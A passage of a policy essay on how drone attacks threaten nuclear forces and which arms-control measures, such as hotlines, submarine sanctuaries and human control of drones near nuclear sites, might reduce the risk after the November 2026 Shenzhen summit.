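Officials have so far raised drone attacks mainly as a grievance. In February 2026 Russia told the Conference on Disarmament that Ukrainian strikes on facilities declared under New START, carried out with Western help, were among the "extremely provocative actions" behind its suspension of the treaty. Russia had many other complaints, including American missile defences, so this doesn't establish that the strikes ended the treaty, but it does suggest that further attacks could make a new one harder to negotiate.

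On 19 November 2026 the presidents of China, Russia and the United States met in Shenzhen and promised "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The nuclear part of their declaration, reproduced in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), is two sentences long and does not mention drones or attacks on nuclear forces. The declaration set no timetable, and Putin said it had no ambitious goals, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

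The next day Russia's deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said there were no grounds to expect formal talks, either with the United States alone or with China as well. According to Kommersant, he added that it would be rash to treat security as a matter of nuclear weapons alone when new kinds of weapons were appearing. He could have meant drones, but also missile defences or weapons in space. On 25 November Putin's aide Yury Ushakov said the three foreign ministries would keep working on the summit's subjects and might return to nuclear risks, according to Life.ru.

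The three governments also disagree about who should negotiate. The United States wants China to accept limits, while Russia wants Britain and France included in any multilateral talks. China said in February that it would not join disarmament negotiations for the time being. In Shenzhen, however, President Xi Jinping did not repeat China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). The omission may mean that China is slightly more open to talks, or it may not be significant.

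Daryl Kimball proposes in the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) that the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France freeze the size of their nuclear forces. A freeze could slow an arms race driven by fear of a disarming strike. But it would do nothing to prevent drone attacks, and a state that lost nuclear forces in one would probably insist on the right to replace them.

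### Hotlines and notifications

Washington and Moscow have had a hotline since 1963. A 1971 agreement also requires them to notify each other immediately if they detect interference with their missile-warning systems that could create a risk of nuclear war between them. After a drone attack on a radar, such a message could let the government that received it deny responsibility before the other side acted on a false suspicion. India and Pakistan used a line between their senior military operations officers to arrange the ceasefire of May 2025.

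A new agreement could require a state to report when it had lost control of an armed drone or underwater vehicle near another state's nuclear forces. It could also cover defensive moves, such as sending mobile launchers into the field, which a government could announce without saying where the launchers were going. New START similarly encouraged each side to explain in advance any increase in readiness that the other might misinterpret.

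The receiving government could check some of these messages against satellite images, but it could not verify a denial within minutes. A state planning a real attack could use the hotline to lie. Governments may also refuse to talk when relations are worst, though few object to hotlines in principle. China declined to follow up nuclear talks held with the United States in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. In October 2026 Ryabkov said that Russia and the United States had no arms-control dialogue beyond occasional meetings at other events, according to RIA Novosti.

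Hotlines are nevertheless the easiest of these measures to expand. They don't require any state to give up weapons or rule out targets, and an attacker that has made a mistake has a strong reason to use one.

### Submarine sanctuaries

In a submarine sanctuary, each side would keep its attack submarines, anti-submarine ships and uncrewed underwater vehicles out of waters where the other's ballistic-missile submarines patrol. Crews would have less reason to fear that an unknown vehicle was hunting them, and leaders would feel less pressure to fire their missiles before they lost them. The Soviet Union proposed such zones during the Cold War, but the United States did not accept them.

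A sanctuary could make the submarines inside it easier to find if the other side cheated. In the search model, a hundred vehicles would have a 20 per cent chance each day of meeting a submarine confined to a sanctuary of 200,000 square kilometres, compared with 3 per cent in a sea of 1.4 million. The submarines' owner could reduce this risk by making the sanctuary larger or by letting the submarines leave at any time.

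The owner would check compliance mostly with its own patrols and seabed sensors. A captured vehicle would be good evidence of a violation, but a faint sound might not be, and a navy might not want to reveal how it had detected an intruder.

Submarine sanctuaries would benefit Russia and China much more than the United States, whose quiet submarines can hide across vast areas of ocean. American commanders would lose the chance to trail Russian and Chinese submarines near their home bases. A sanctuary in the Barents Sea could also shelter Russian attack submarines and warships that threaten Norway, while one in the South China Sea might appear to endorse Chinese claims to disputed waters. Banning only uncrewed vehicles from these areas would be a smaller concession, but crewed attack submarines could still hunt there.

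### Keeping a person in control

In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their agreement does not cover conventional drones that might attack a nuclear base by mistake. A new rule could require a person to approve every target within a certain distance of known nuclear forces.

If 200 autonomous drones each had a 1 per cent chance of attacking a nuclear launcher by mistake, the chance of at least one such attack would be 87 per cent. Human operators who caught nine in ten of these mistakes would cut it to 18 per cent, but they would need a working video link and the ability to recognise the launcher.

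Ukraine and Russia would both resist a rule requiring operator control where jamming cuts the link between operator and drone. They could instead program drones not to attack inside listed areas. This would work without an operator, but the drone would have to determine its location, and jamming can interfere with navigation too. The restriction would also protect only fixed sites, since no state will publish the location of a mobile launcher in the field.

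Outsiders could not verify compliance with such a rule by looking at a drone, because an update can change its software without altering the hardware. A state could voluntarily demonstrate its safeguards or release flight records after an accident. UNIDIR (2025), the United Nations' disarmament research institute, uses the term "demonstrative verification" for efforts by states to prove their compliance without a treaty. Such efforts could reassure a government that was willing to listen, but they would not prove that every drone had the same software.

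### Small drones, non-nuclear states and armed groups

Agreements are more likely to work if they restrict targets than if they limit the number of small drones. A numerical limit would not prevent an attack like Spiderweb, in which Ukraine used 117 drones. Russia alone made 1.5 million in a year, and an inspector who accounted for 99.99 per cent of them would still miss 150. Many of the parts also have civilian uses, and a short-range quadcopter fits in an ordinary van.

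States without nuclear weapons have some reason to accept restrictions on targets, because fallout or a wider war could harm them too. But a state facing a nuclear-armed invader may see attacks on the invader's bases as one of its few ways to hurt it. In return for sparing those bases, it would probably want protection for its own power stations, or a promise that the invader would not attack it with nuclear weapons. Allies that supply drones or intelligence could also make their help conditional on sparing certain targets, though the invader might then hold those allies responsible for every attack.

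Armed groups cannot join a treaty between states. Some have signed public commitments not to use landmines through Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, and groups that want international recognition might also promise to avoid nuclear sites. A group hoping to start a nuclear war would ignore such a promise. Governments would have to stop these groups through policing, intelligence and pressure on their sponsors. One model is Security Council Resolution 1540, which since 2004 has required every state to prevent armed groups from acquiring nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution could require states to outlaw preparations on their territory for attacks on nuclear forces. It would be much harder to enforce than Resolution 1540, because the equipment for a quadcopter attack is sold openly.
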